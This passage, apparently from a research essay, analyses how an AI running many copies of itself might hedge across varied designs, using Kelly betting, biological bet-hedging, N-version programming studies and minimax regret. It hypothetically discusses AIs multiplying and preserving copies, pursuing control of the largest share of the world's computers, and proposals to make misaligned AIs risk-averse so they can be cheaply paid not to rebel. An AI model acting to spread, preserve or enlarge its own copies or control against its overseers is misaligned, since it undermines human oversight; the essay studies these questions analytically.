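An AI with a g of 1/2 shows how both claims can be true. Its best split is 69/31. Suppose it competes with a Kelly gambler who splits 60/40, and both face the same sequence of good and bad periods. The probability that the Kelly gambler is ahead is 62% after ten periods, about 82% after 100 and about 99.9% after 1,000. Yet the AI gets more expected utility from its own split at every horizon, because it can be enormously ahead in the minority of histories where it leads. For this AI, using the 60/40 split for 100 periods would be as bad as throwing away 61% of its copies at the start and then using 69/31, and the loss grows with the number of periods.

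Samuelson returned to the subject in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (Samuelson, 2011), also a reprint. He concedes that the Kelly gambler will almost surely beat someone who follows their own taste for risk, but still defends following that taste.

*A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections* (Ziemba, 2016) defends Kelly betting as a practical method but accepts most of Samuelson's theoretical points. The Kelly strategy maximises expected utility only for a logarithmic utility curve, and it can lose heavily over any finite period. One simulation had 1,000 runs of 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14% on the stake. Starting from $1,000, the median Kelly gambler finished with about $17,000, and 166 finished with more than $100,000. But 130 were no better off than at the start, and the unluckiest had $18 left. Among gamblers who bet half as much, which corresponds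 roughly to a g of 2, only 46 were no better off than at the start, but just one finished with more than $100,000.

Ziemba also cites David Luenberger's result that investors who care only about the infinitely distant future, and not about any finite stretch of gains or losses, should rank strategies by the expected logarithm of growth, or by some trade-off between that and its variance. An AI could have a goal like this, but the chess robot does not. It values the games it wins this year, and being ahead in the infinite future would not make up for winning fewer of them.

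The long run may also be too long to matter in practice. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the logarithmic strategy can take a very long time to pull ahead when the bets are risky, but does so fairly quickly when risk is low. In one of Tal and Tran's simulations, two competing lineages changed places for the last time after somewhat more than 500 generations.

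Tal and Tran give a different argument for Kelly's strategy, which does not depend on the long run. They treat two lineages as players in a game. A lineage succeeds if it ends up larger than its rival without first falling below an extinction level. Kelly's strategy is the game's only symmetric equilibrium (a strategy that is the best reply to itself) in which neither side randomises. This holds for any number of generations, even when the risk of extinction is low.

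The result holds only if the lineages' starting sizes are random. Otherwise, a rival that put 61% on a would narrowly beat the 60/40 mix in every good generation, so it would win 60% of one-generation games. With random starting sizes, such a small lead barely improves the rival's chance of winning.

The goal in Tal and Tran's game is to be ahead by any margin. An AI that cares only about outgrowing a similar rival might therefore hedge as Kelly recommends, even over a short period. An AI that cares about how many copies it has, or how much work they do, would not have this reason to hedge. Kelly's supporters have proved what almost always happens to those who follow his rule, but Samuelson proved that an agent may reasonably prefer something else. Samuelson's point is decisive for an AI that maximises expected utility, unless its utility is logarithmic or its goal is to win a contest like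 Tal and Tran's.

### Who chooses for the copies?

In the mixed population, the individuals that choose b seem to be at a disadvantage, since each would have more offspring on average by choosing a. William Cooper and R. H. Kaplan argued in 1982 that they are altruists of an unusual kind. Cooper (2013) explains the idea in *How Portfolio Theory Parallels Evolutionary Biology and Predicts Design by Coin-flipping*, using rabbits that live where half the winters are snowy. White rabbits triple in number in a snowy winter, dark rabbits double in a snowless one, and each colour's numbers otherwise stay the same.

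Over ten winters, five of them snowy, an all-white population multiplies by 243 and an all-dark one by 32. A population that is three-quarters white and one-quarter dark multiplies by 298. Cooper calls this "coin-flipping altruism" because chance decides each rabbit's colour, and the dark ones have fewer offspring on average than the white ones but help the population grow faster.

The coin flip matters because the proportions have to be restored after every winter. If rabbits had only young of their own colour, a snowy winter would leave too many white rabbits for the next one. In Brennan and Lo's gamble, a single generation would leave only one type, and the next change in conditions would kill it. An AI whose variants copied only themselves would lose its hedge in the same way, as the most recently successful variants crowded out the others, so it would have to keep rebuilding the variety.

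In *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* (1999), the biologist Alan Grafen rejected the idea that bet-hedging involves a sacrifice. He argued that biologists should measure an individual's offspring as a share of the population, not as a number. One offspring in a population of ten then counts for more than a thousand in a population of a million, because it makes up a tenth of the next generation's ancestry rather than a thousandth.

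This holds for Cooper's rabbits. At the best mix, the population grows by a factor of 2.5 in a snowy winter and 1.25 in a snowless one. Relative to the population, a white rabbit's success is 3/2.5 = 1.2 in a snowy winter and 1/1.25 = 0.8 in a snowless one, which averages 1. A dark rabbit's is 1/2.5 = 0.4 and 2/1.25 = 1.6, which also averages 1. A dark rabbit has fewer young on average, but it has more of them in snowless winters, when the population grows less and each one makes up a larger share of it. The same is true of Brennan and Lo's gamble, where choosing a and choosing b both give an average relative success of 1 at the 60/40 mix.

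On Grafen's account, each individual maximises its expected relative success, and the variation in its own number of offspring does not matter. He imagines a species in which some individuals divide their reproductive effort evenly between offspring that survive only in wet environments and offspring that survive only in dry ones, while others each toss a coin and favour one kind. If the tosses are independent, both types do equally well, although the coin-tossers' individual results vary more. Grafen accepts that the genotype with the highest geometric mean wins, but he says that a genotype, meaning all the individuals that share a set of genes, "does not make decisions".

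An AI that designs its own fleet of copies makes decisions for the whole fleet, so it resembles an investor more than a population of cells. Lacoste and colleagues see the cells' lack of such a decision-maker as the main limit of the analogy between biology and finance. The AI can choose the set of copies it expects to serve its own goal best. It does not have to treat the geometric mean as its goal, as Cooper's population in effect does, or care about relative success, as Grafen's individuals do.

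Whether the fleet hedges would still depend on what each copy cared about. If every copy cared only about its own success and chose for itself, all of them would choose a, whether or not they disliked risk, because a has the better chance of success. The fleet would then have no hedge. Some copies will choose b only if the original can make them do so, or if they care about the fleet's total and have a bent utility curve. The original could also assign actions directly instead of having copies choose at random. With three copies, it could assign two to a and one to b. If each copy chose at random with 60/40 odds, all three would choose the same action 28% of the time.

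Grafen's argument would apply more directly to an AI whose goal was itself relative, such as controlling the largest possible share of the world's computers. Even then, hedging would not always be the best strategy. Suppose that an AI is small compared with its rivals, who have put 90% of their resources on a and 10% on b. Putting everything on a would multiply the AI's expected share by 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, while putting everything on b would multiply it by 0.4/0.1, or 4. The AI should therefore bet entirely on b, which its rivals have neglected. Its copies would all be alike, even though they would make the world as a whole more varied.

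### Which goals would make an AI risk-averse?

Whether an AI would hedge in this gamble therefore depends mostly on the shape of its goal. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) explains how a final goal determines an AI's attitude to risk in resources. Suppose an AI values every paperclip equally and can always turn one more unit of resources into one more paperclip. If it is rational and knows these facts, it must be risk-neutral about resources too. It would choose "always a" for its copies if each copy made the same number of paperclips.

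The curve bends if the AI values each further paperclip less than the last, or if it gets fewer paperclips from each further unit of resources. A chess robot that values every win equally might run short of good opponents, so its thousandth copy would add far fewer wins than its first. It would then be risk-averse about copies even though it was risk-neutral about wins. Many ordinary goals probably run into similar limits, so utility is less often linear in copies than in the goal itself.

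Other goals are bounded, meaning that their utility can never exceed some level, or satiable, meaning that the agent can reach a point where it wants no more. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that some unintended preferences that AIs may develop would take little to satisfy, and that developers should consider satisfying them. An AI that needed only five surviving copies after ten periods would have a strong reason to use the 60/40 mix, which leaves at least six for each original, while "always a" would almost certainly leave none.

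Forethought, a research organisation, proposes training AIs to have a particular bounded curve over money,

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. This is constant absolute risk aversion, which means that the AI's attitude to a bet of a given size in dollars does not change as it gets richer. It would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the whole universe. The aim is to make it cheap to pay a misaligned AI not to rebel.

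If such an AI could split its money between a and b for one period, with the right choice tripling the stake, it would put everything on a when it had less than about $13.50. Above that, it would put about $13.50 more on a than on b, however rich it was. That is a 57/43 split for an AI with $100, and almost exactly an even split for one with $1 million. This fits Samuelson's finding that, when utility is bounded above and finite at zero wealth, the best strategy is usually riskier than Kelly's for a poor agent and safer for a rich one. So an AI with a bounded goal might start with identical copies and diversify as their number grew.

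However, a bounded goal does not always limit how many resources an AI can use. An AI that wanted only to keep one house standing could still use more guards, more backups and more warning of attacks. If a powerful enemy threatened the house, extra resources might be worth more to the AI than the ones it already had, because they could decide the outcome. Its utility curve over resources might then bend upwards over some range, which would make the AI risk-seeking in that range.

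Forethought also considers whether having many copies would lead an AI to abandon its risk aversion. With many kinds of risk aversion, each copy might refuse a bet on its own but prefer that all the copies take it, because independent wins and losses largely cancel out. The copies might then agree to act as if they were risk-neutral. This argument fails for agents with constant absolute risk aversion, which would refuse the whole set of independent bets if they would refuse each one alone. It also does not apply to Brennan and Lo's gamble, because every copy that chooses a wins or loses at the same time, so adding more copies that choose a does not reduce the risk.

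We don't know whether developers could train an AI to have a chosen curve. Forethought reports early experiments in which models learned risk aversion from small bets and mostly extended it to enormous ones. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that models trained on twelve written descriptions of a risk-averse character also came to prefer more short-sighted rewards. This side effect could weaken the case for hedging, since a short-sighted AI would care less about the later periods that the hedge protects.

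An AI's situation might also make it act cautiously or recklessly. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents* (2025) studies agents whose task ends if their resources run out. The cut-off alone can make them avoid risk or seek it, and can create a conflict between their interests and those of the people they work for, who may not face the same cut-off.

The best evidence about current models comes from *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026). In one test, the researchers offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. The sure amount that a model considered equal to the gamble rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which the researchers count as fully risk-neutral. They found that newer models are more likely to calculate expected value and choose the option where it is higher, often regardless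 of what the bet is about. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse, and Claude Opus 5.5 was much more so and often refused to choose. The researchers conclude that more capable models do not inevitably become risk-neutral.

A model that only compared expected values in Brennan and Lo's gamble would choose "always a" and make all its copies alike. But Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers to lottery questions may not predict how a model acts as an agent. They also did not separate a model's dislike of risk from how much it values each extra token. A model could be risk-neutral about tokens in a test and still have a goal that a few surviving copies would satisfy.

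## When does variety pay an agent that does not mind risk?

In Brennan and Lo's gamble, a risk-neutral AI made all its copies alike because it valued every extra copy as much as the last. But a chess AI that runs short of good opponents gets less from each extra copy, even if it values every game equally. An AI may also value ten surviving copies hardly more than one. In such cases, varied copies can raise the average amount of chess, so even an AI that cares only about the average would want them.

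### When one survivor is enough

Suppose an AI runs ten copies of design A for a year, and any copy that survives can restore the whole fleet at the end of it. Each copy breaks down with probability 0.2, independently of the others. Design A also has a flaw that destroys every copy at once with probability 0.05, which is a common-cause failure. With n copies, the chance of losing all of them is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^n.

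The chance that every copy fails is 24% with one copy, 8.8% with two and 5.8% with three. With ten copies it is almost exactly 5%, nearly all of it from the shared flaw, so adding more makes practically no difference.

Now suppose the AI replaces five of the copies with design B. These break down individually just as often, and their own shared flaw is twice as likely, with a probability of 0.10. If the two flaws are independent, the chance of losing both halves of the fleet is

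(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^5) × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.2^5) ≈ 0.005, or 0.5%.

| Fleet | Chance of losing every copy | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Ten of A | 5.0% | 7.60 |
| Nine of A, one of B | 1.4% | 7.56 |
| Eight of A, two of B | 0.7% | 7.52 |
| Five of A, five of B | 0.5% | 7.40 |

The even split reduces the average number of surviving copies by 0.2 and makes losing every copy about ten times less likely. Including just one copy of B provides most of that protection.

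A risk-neutral AI that valued each survivor equally would choose ten copies of A. But if one survivor can rebuild the fleet, the AI starts the next year with ten copies unless it has lost them all. If it faces the same risks every year, an all-A fleet lasts 20 years on average, and an evenly mixed fleet lasts about 198. An AI that wanted to play as many games of chess as possible would therefore choose the mixed fleet, even though B is no better than A in any respect.

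A limit on the number of copies has the same effect in Brennan and Lo's gamble. "Always a" had the higher average there because the copies could triple without limit. Suppose instead that the AI has a fixed number of computers and refills them from the survivors after each period. "Always a" then has a 0.6% chance of leaving any copies after ten periods, so it fills 0.6% of the computers on average. The 60/40 mix fills all of them every time, as does any split with at least a third of the copies on each action.

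Variety can lower the AI's chance of success when it needs many survivors, just as two ships were worse than one for Sempronius when he needed his whole cargo. If the work requires at least six surviving copies, ten copies of A have a 92% chance of leaving enough, compared with 83% for the even split.

### When only the best result counts

Suppose ten copies each design a chess program and the AI uses only the best one. A cautious method always produces a program that wins 70% of its games. A bold method relies on a new idea that is equally likely to work or fail, and its programs win 90% of their games if it works and 40% if it doesn't. Ten bold copies give the AI a program that wins 65% of its games on average, compared with 70% from ten cautious copies, because the idea works for all of the bold copies or none. Nine cautious copies and one bold one give it 80% on average, because the AI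 can use a cautious program if the idea fails.

In other searches, the AI needs only one answer and wants it quickly. *Quantum portfolios* (Maurer, Hogg and Huberman, 2014) shows why varying the method helps when nobody knows which one suits the problem. The paper is about quantum computers, but its argument applies to any series of independent tries. If a method succeeds with probability p on each try, it needs 1/p tries on average. An AI that picks a method at random and sticks with it therefore needs, on average, the mean of 1/p across the methods. An AI that picks again before every try needs 1 divided by the mean of p, which is smaller unless all the methods are equally good.

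For example, suppose one of two methods succeeds half the time and the other a tenth of the time. An agent that picks one at random and sticks with it needs an average of 2 tries with the better method or 10 with the worse, so 6 overall. If it picks at random again before each try, it needs 3.3 on average, and the standard deviation falls from about 7.9 tries to 2.8. Variety also helps two copies working side by side, each making one try a minute. They take 3.3 minutes on average if both use the same randomly chosen method, but 1.8 if each uses a different one.

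An algorithm portfolio is a set of solvers that run together on one problem. In *An Economics Approach to Hard Computational Problems*, Huberman, Lukose and Hogg (1997) used ideas about risk from economics to combine algorithms into programs they called "unequivocally preferable" to any of the component algorithms.

Mixing solvers can help even when the AI knows exactly how each one behaves. Suppose a steady solver always takes 10 minutes, while an erratic one takes 1 minute with probability 0.3 and 100 minutes otherwise, for an average of about 70 minutes. Two computers that both run the steady solver still take 10 minutes. If each runs a different solver and the AI stops as soon as either finishes, the average is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.3 minutes.

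Gomes and Selman (2013), in *Algorithm Portfolio Design*, found this effect, and limits to it, in real solvers. The task was to fill a 20-by-20 grid so that each of 20 symbols appeared once in every row and column. They ran each solver 10,000 times and counted how often it had to undo a choice. Brelaz-S was more likely to finish almost immediately, but R-Brelaz-R was more likely to have finished once a search had gone beyond about five undone choices.

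With two processors, two copies of R-Brelaz-R had the lowest expected time. With five, the best choice was two copies of Brelaz-S and three of R-Brelaz-R. With twenty, it was twenty copies of Brelaz-S, since at least one was likely to succeed quickly. When the researchers filled in 20% of the grid beforehand, R-Brelaz-R was more likely than the others to have finished at any given point, so there was no reason to include another solver. Gomes and Selman often found that one solver was ahead at every point like this, and suggested that this may be because people tune their methods to particular kinds of problem.

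Twenty copies of Brelaz-S are useful only because the program makes some choices at random, so each copy searches differently. An AI whose copies act partly at random would get this kind of variety without changing the copies' design. If the copies followed fixed rules from the same starting point, the second would repeat the first one's work and save no time.

### When similar copies get in each other's way

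Copies can also compete for something scarce. Suppose a chess AI has ten copies, each able to play 100 games a day. One website has enough good opponents for 600 games of fast chess a day, and another has enough for 400 games of slow chess. Ten fast-chess specialists would play 600 games a day. Six fast specialists and four slow ones would play 1,000, or 920 if the slow specialists played only 80 games each.

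This is division of labour rather than hedging, because the AI gains whatever happens. But scarcity can also give a risk-neutral AI a reason to hedge. Suppose one of the two websites will close, and the fast one has a 60% chance of staying open. Ten fast specialists would average 0.6 × 600 = 360 games a day, because the fast website has enough opponents for only six of them. Six fast specialists and four slow ones, each playing 100 games a day if their website stays open, would average 0.6 × 600 + 0.4 × 400 = 520.

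### Do separately written programs fail separately?

The mixed fleet of A and B had a 0.5% chance of total loss because the two flaws were independent. If B's flaw struck half of the times that A's did, the chance would be about 2.5%. If it always struck when A's did, the chance would be 5%, the same as with ten copies of A. These figures assume that the flaws strike by chance, not because an attacker looks for them.

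Engineers faced the same question with N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program to the same specification and the system uses the majority output. If each version failed on one input in a thousand, independently of the others, any given pair would fail together on one input in a million.

Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of this assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, write the same program without discussing it. The program was for a simple anti-missile system. It checked radar data against 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points would fit inside a circle of a given size, to determine whether to launch an interceptor.

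Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests, comparing 241 outputs per test with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

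The protection a second program gave depended heavily on the pair. One Irvine program failed all 323 tests that one Virginia program failed, although it failed fewer than one test in a thousand overall. Another Irvine program failed 260 tests, but no Virginia program failed any of those.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For instance, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, not only if it is 0. The students also gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

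Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their result might not apply to other programs. Their programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, and most of the students had little professional experience. They also said that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, but that this did not mean it should never be used. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had made inaccurate statements about it. According to Shape of Code, later experiments also found shared mistakes, though in varying proportions.

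Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using the original specification and three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 initial tests. At least two of those 48 programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. The most common mistake was to treat the circle that passes through three points as the smallest circle containing them, when a smaller one sometimes exists. Many programs made this mistake, including programs in different languages and from different companies' models.

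Majority voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for much of that difference. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting was very good at overruling one bad program but did little to correct the mistake that many programs shared. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 tests.

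### Why failures coincide

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programs can fail together even when their authors work completely independently. Let θ be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on a given input, so that θ measures how hard the input is. If two programmers are chosen at random, the chance that both their programs fail on a random input is

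(mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the chance that the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice programs fail together more often than that.

Suppose one input in a hundred is hard, one program in ten fails on any given hard input, and no program fails on the others. An average program then fails on one input in a thousand. Two programs fail together on one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent. Adding the second program still makes it ten times less likely that every program fails, and adding a third makes it ten times less likely again. A second copy of the first program would make no difference. An AI that needs only one working variant can therefore gain a lot from variants whose failures are far from independent.

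Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each input then has a separate difficulty for each method, and the covariance between the two difficulties replaces the variance. The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, but unlike a variance, it can also be negative, if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In that case, the programs would in theory fail together less often than independent ones. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, reached a similar result for hardware whose chance of failure varies with its surroundings.

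According to this theory, an AI should choose variants that have trouble in different situations, even if some of them are worse on average. Asking several copies to write the software separately would be a weaker safeguard, because they would probably find the same things hard.

Checking whether a choice of variants has worked is difficult. If two programs each failed once in 100,000 hours and their failures were independent, they would fail together once in ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot establish independence for software that has to be this reliable. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that using different designs increases reliability to some extent, but no agreement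 on how much.

### The Space Shuttle's fifth computer

The Space Shuttle had four computers running identical software in critical phases of flight, which protected it against hardware failures. NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System* explains that the original design had no backup for these four. Engineers later worried that one software error could affect all of them, so they loaded a fifth computer with separately written software that could continue the ascent or bring the Shuttle home.

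*The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (Garman, 1981) describes how this worked. IBM wrote the main software and Rockwell wrote the backup. The two programs used different operating systems but the same requirements, programming language and compiler. The backup followed the mission by reading the main computers' data, and the astronauts could switch control to it. To prevent faults from spreading, it stopped reading any channel on which data arrived unexpectedly.

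About 20 minutes before the Shuttle's planned first launch on 10 April 1981, the backup computer failed to synchronise with the main computers. When engineers had switched on the first computer 30 hours earlier, a timing error with a 1 in 67 chance had put some processes in the main software out of step with the rest. The main computers seemed to be running perfectly, but some of their data reached the backup one cycle early, so the backup ignored those channels. The Shuttle launched two days later.

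Garman, a NASA software official, writes that the error was not critical to the flight. He also reports that engineers still disagreed about whether the backup had made the whole system more reliable, because it added complexity. This is one insider's account from soon after the first flight, so it isn't enough to settle the question. An AI would add similar complexity if its variants had to exchange data or take over from one another, but it would avoid most of that if they worked separately.

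The calculation for designs A and B also assumed that a failed copy stops. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* examined 55 software incidents, mostly in aerospace, from 1962 to 2023. In 85% of them, the software produced wrong output instead of stopping. An AI whose copies failed this way would need to work out which copy was right, so having one good copy might not be enough.

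Two different programs can reveal an error by disagreeing, but their disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that switch to a safe state when this happens. The Airbus A310's slat and flap control system disconnects if its two programs differ by too much for too long. On part of the Swedish railways, the signals turn red. An AI that can't safely pause would need at least three variants and a majority vote, and would then depend on most of them being right.

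Prokop also found that 40% of the incidents happened because code was missing, often for a situation nobody had foreseen. None of the incidents came from the programming language, compiler or operating system. She concludes that engineers who want dissimilar software should start with different requirements. The Shuttle's backup would not have met that standard, since IBM and Rockwell worked from the same requirements. Likewise, if an AI builds all its variants from one account of what could happen, none of them will be prepared for anything the account leaves out.

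## What if the AI does not know which model of the world is right?

In the examples so far, the AI knew the odds: *a* would pay off 60% of the time, or design B had a one in ten chance of a fatal flaw. An AI that builds a fleet for an unfamiliar situation may instead have several models of how the world works, each with different odds, without being sure which is right.

Suppose a chess AI has a familiar design, A, whose copies win 50% of their games. It has also written a new design, B. Every copy of B will have the same win rate, somewhere between 30% and 90%, depending on how opponents respond to B's style. Each copy plays the same number of games, and the AI wants as many wins as possible. It must decide what share of its copies should use B.

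### Averaging over models

A Bayesian agent gives each model a probability, revises those probabilities as evidence arrives, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose the AI has one model that predicts a 90% win rate for B and another that predicts 30%. If it gives the first model a probability of 0.7, it expects B to win 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72% of its games. Uncertainty lowers the estimate from 90% to 72%, but that is still above A's 50%, so the AI gives B to every copy.

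If b is B's win rate and s is the share of copies that use B, the fleet wins this proportion of its games:

0.5 + (b − 0.5)s.

A Bayesian AI that values every win equally can choose its split using only the expected value of b. If that value is above 0.5, each copy moved from A to B raises the expected number of wins, so the AI does best to assign every copy to B. Below 0.5, it does best to assign every copy to A. With these two models, the AI switches from all B to all A when the probability of the optimistic model falls below one-third. At exactly one-third, every split is equally good.

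The payoffs in this example are additive: each copy's wins add to the total in the same way whatever the other copies do. Doubt about which model is right therefore changes the AI's estimate but gives it no reason to split the fleet. A risk-averse Bayesian AI might still split it.

### Manski's planner

The economist Charles Manski studies choices in which nobody has good grounds for any particular probability. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (2009), he imagines a disease called x-pox that infects everyone and kills anyone who goes untreated. There are two treatments. Researchers know that one works, but not which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency has no time for tests. Giving everybody the same treatment would save either everyone or no one, while giving each treatment to half the population would certainly save half. Manski thinks one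 can reasonably argue for either policy.

An earlier version in Manski (2005), *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks*, adds probabilities of 0.7 that one treatment works and 0.3 that the other does. A Bayesian agency then faces much the same choice as in Brennan and Lo's gamble. The agency gives everyone the treatment more likely to work if it values every survivor equally, but gives it to only 70% of people if its utility is logarithmic.

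Manski prefers minimax regret, a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 and that needs no probabilities. The regret of a choice is how much worse its result is than that of the best choice for the world as it turns out to be. The planner works out the largest regret each choice could lead to, and picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest.

The chess AI can apply the rule by checking the two ends of B's range. If B wins 90% of its games, the AI should have given it to every copy, so each copy left on A costs 0.4 wins per game. The regret is 0.4(1 − s). If B wins 30%, the AI should have kept every copy on A, and the regret is 0.2s. Raising s reduces one regret and increases the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

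0.4(1 − s) = 0.2s, which gives s = 2/3.

In general, if the known option is worth W and the unknown one is worth between L and U, the unknown option gets a share of (U − W)/(U − L). Here that is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

| Rule | Share given B | Fleet's win rate if B wins 30% | Fleet's win rate if B wins 90% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best worst case | 0% | 50% | 50% | 40 points |
| Highest average, all rates equally likely | 100% | 30% | 90% | 20 points |
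| Minimax regret | 67% | 37% | 77% | 13 points |

An AI that looks only at the worst case gives B to no copies, because B might win only 30% of its games. It would do the same if B could win anywhere from 49% to 100%. Manski calls this reasoning "ultra-conservative". A Bayesian AI that thinks every rate from 30% to 90% is equally likely expects B to win 60% of its games, so it gives B to every copy.

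Manski proved that when either of two options could be the better one, minimax regret splits between them under mild conditions, whatever the shape of the utility curve. The shape does affect the proportions, and with logarithmic utility B's share would be 53% instead of 67%. A minimax-regret AI would therefore hedge even if it valued every win equally, unlike a Bayesian in the same position.

The AI might not need a mixed fleet if it had more than two designs to choose from. If a generalist design had a win rate that always fell two-thirds of the way from A's to B's, using it for every copy would give the same largest regret as the split.

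### When everything is equally uncertain

Harry Markowitz, who founded modern portfolio theory, said he divided his own savings equally between bonds and shares: "My intention was to minimize my future regret." *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity* (Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal, 2011) quotes this remark and shows how worst-case reasoning can also lead to an even split. The investor in the paper has a best-guess model of N assets but also considers every other model within a distance κ of it, and chooses the portfolio with the least risk under the worst of these models. As κ grows, the best portfolio approaches equal shares in all N assets.

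For one common measure of risk, the worst-case risk of a portfolio is

risk under the best guess + cκ√(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²),

where the w's are the shares of the assets and c is a constant. The square root equals 1 if all the money is in one asset and 1/√N if the shares are equal, which is about 0.32 for ten assets. When κ is large, this term outweighs any differences in the best guess. The reason is that κ limits the total error in the model across all the assets. If the investor holds only one asset, the whole error may fall on it, but the same total does less damage to a portfolio of ten.

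The result depends on judging each portfolio by its worst case and on being about equally unsure of every asset. It does not depend on ordinary risk aversion, because the formula has the same form if risk simply means the average loss. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*, a forum post that applies the result to charitable donations, stresses the condition of about equal uncertainty. The chess AI does not meet that condition because it knows A's win rate, so it put all of its copies on A by the same worst-case reasoning.

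The result also holds only if losses can keep growing as the models get worse. A chess program's losses are limited, because the worst it can do is win no games. Hsieh and Gan (2026) prove in *Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization* that when returns have fixed limits and ambiguity is extreme, the optimal portfolio puts everything in the asset with the best worst case. If all the worst cases are equally bad, every split is optimal. Under those conditions, an AI that thought any of its designs might fail completely would have no reason to prefer an even split to a single design.

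Pflug and colleagues say they are not recommending equal shares in general. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) adds that equal shares can beat a portfolio based on poor estimates but still be far from the best one. An even split is a reasonable fallback for an AI that can hardly tell its designs apart, but it is wasteful if the AI has good evidence about them.

### Objections to minimax regret

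Adding an option that a minimax-regret agent does not use can change how it uses the others. Suppose the chess AI thinks of a third design, C, whose win rate falls steadily from 70% to zero as B's rises from 30% to 90%. If B wins only 30%, the best possible result is now 70% instead of 50%, so the regret of any mix of A and B rises from 0.2s to 0.2 + 0.2s, where s is the share of copies that use B. If B wins 90%, the regret is unchanged. The two regrets are now equal when s is one-third, which is half its previous value. The AI therefore switches half of the copies that would have used B to A, even though it gives C to none of them.

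An expected-utility maximiser gives each option a value that does not depend on what else is available, so an option it rejects has no effect on its choice among the rest. A regret minimiser's choice can depend on the options it rejects, so no fixed order of preference can represent its choices, as *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes this dependence as a very widespread problem. An AI that follows minimax regret is not an expected-utility maximiser, and it would be a mistake to combine its reasons for hedging with theorems about agents that are.

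Defenders of the rule can reply that C is relevant because it shows that the AI could have done better in one of the possible worlds. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, defends the rule by its results rather than its consistency. A choice with a small maximum regret is close to the best one whatever the truth is, and he considers this desirable in itself.

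This defence is most convincing when the AI has no evidence about where in the range B's win rate lies. The basic rule ignores evidence that B will do well, however strong, unless that evidence rules out one end of the range. The rule is also sensitive to the ends of the range, which the AI may have little reason to trust more than its probabilities. If the AI allowed that B might win no games, B's share would fall from 67% to 44%.

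A newer objection is that a minimax-regret planner may later want to abandon its plan. A Bayesian could choose the two-thirds split only if it gave the optimistic model a probability of exactly one-third, at which it would not care how the copies were divided. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, show that a minimax-regret plan for responding to data generally amounts to acting on probabilities like these, which come from the structure of the problem and not from the planner's beliefs. Once the data arrive, the planner may find the plan unreasonable, a problem that a Bayesian does not have. Lim and Park propose that planners predict what they will want to do after each possible result and plan for that. This requires probabilities for what the data will show, but not for the underlying truth.

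Agents that use a set of probability distributions can also have trouble learning. Halpern and Leung (2013) note in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* that such an agent does not always learn as it should if it updates each distribution separately. They propose giving the distributions different weights. Such fixes make a regret minimiser more like a Bayesian.

### Variety as an experiment

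The AI can also learn from a mixed fleet which model is right. In what Manski calls adaptive diversification, a planner divides people between treatments, observes the results and shifts towards the treatment that does better. In his example, a school district could add a summer programme before high school. Without it, pupils complete an average of 2.7 of the four grades. With it, the average could be anything from 0 to 4, so a planner using minimax regret would assign (4 − 2.7)/4 = 32.5% of pupils to the programme.

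A year later, 90% of the pupils who took the programme have completed their first grade. The programme's average must therefore be between 0.9 and 3.9, so the district raises the share of the next group that takes the programme to 40%. As later results narrow the range, the district raises the share to 50%, then 70%. After four years the district knows that the average is 3.1, and every pupil takes the programme.

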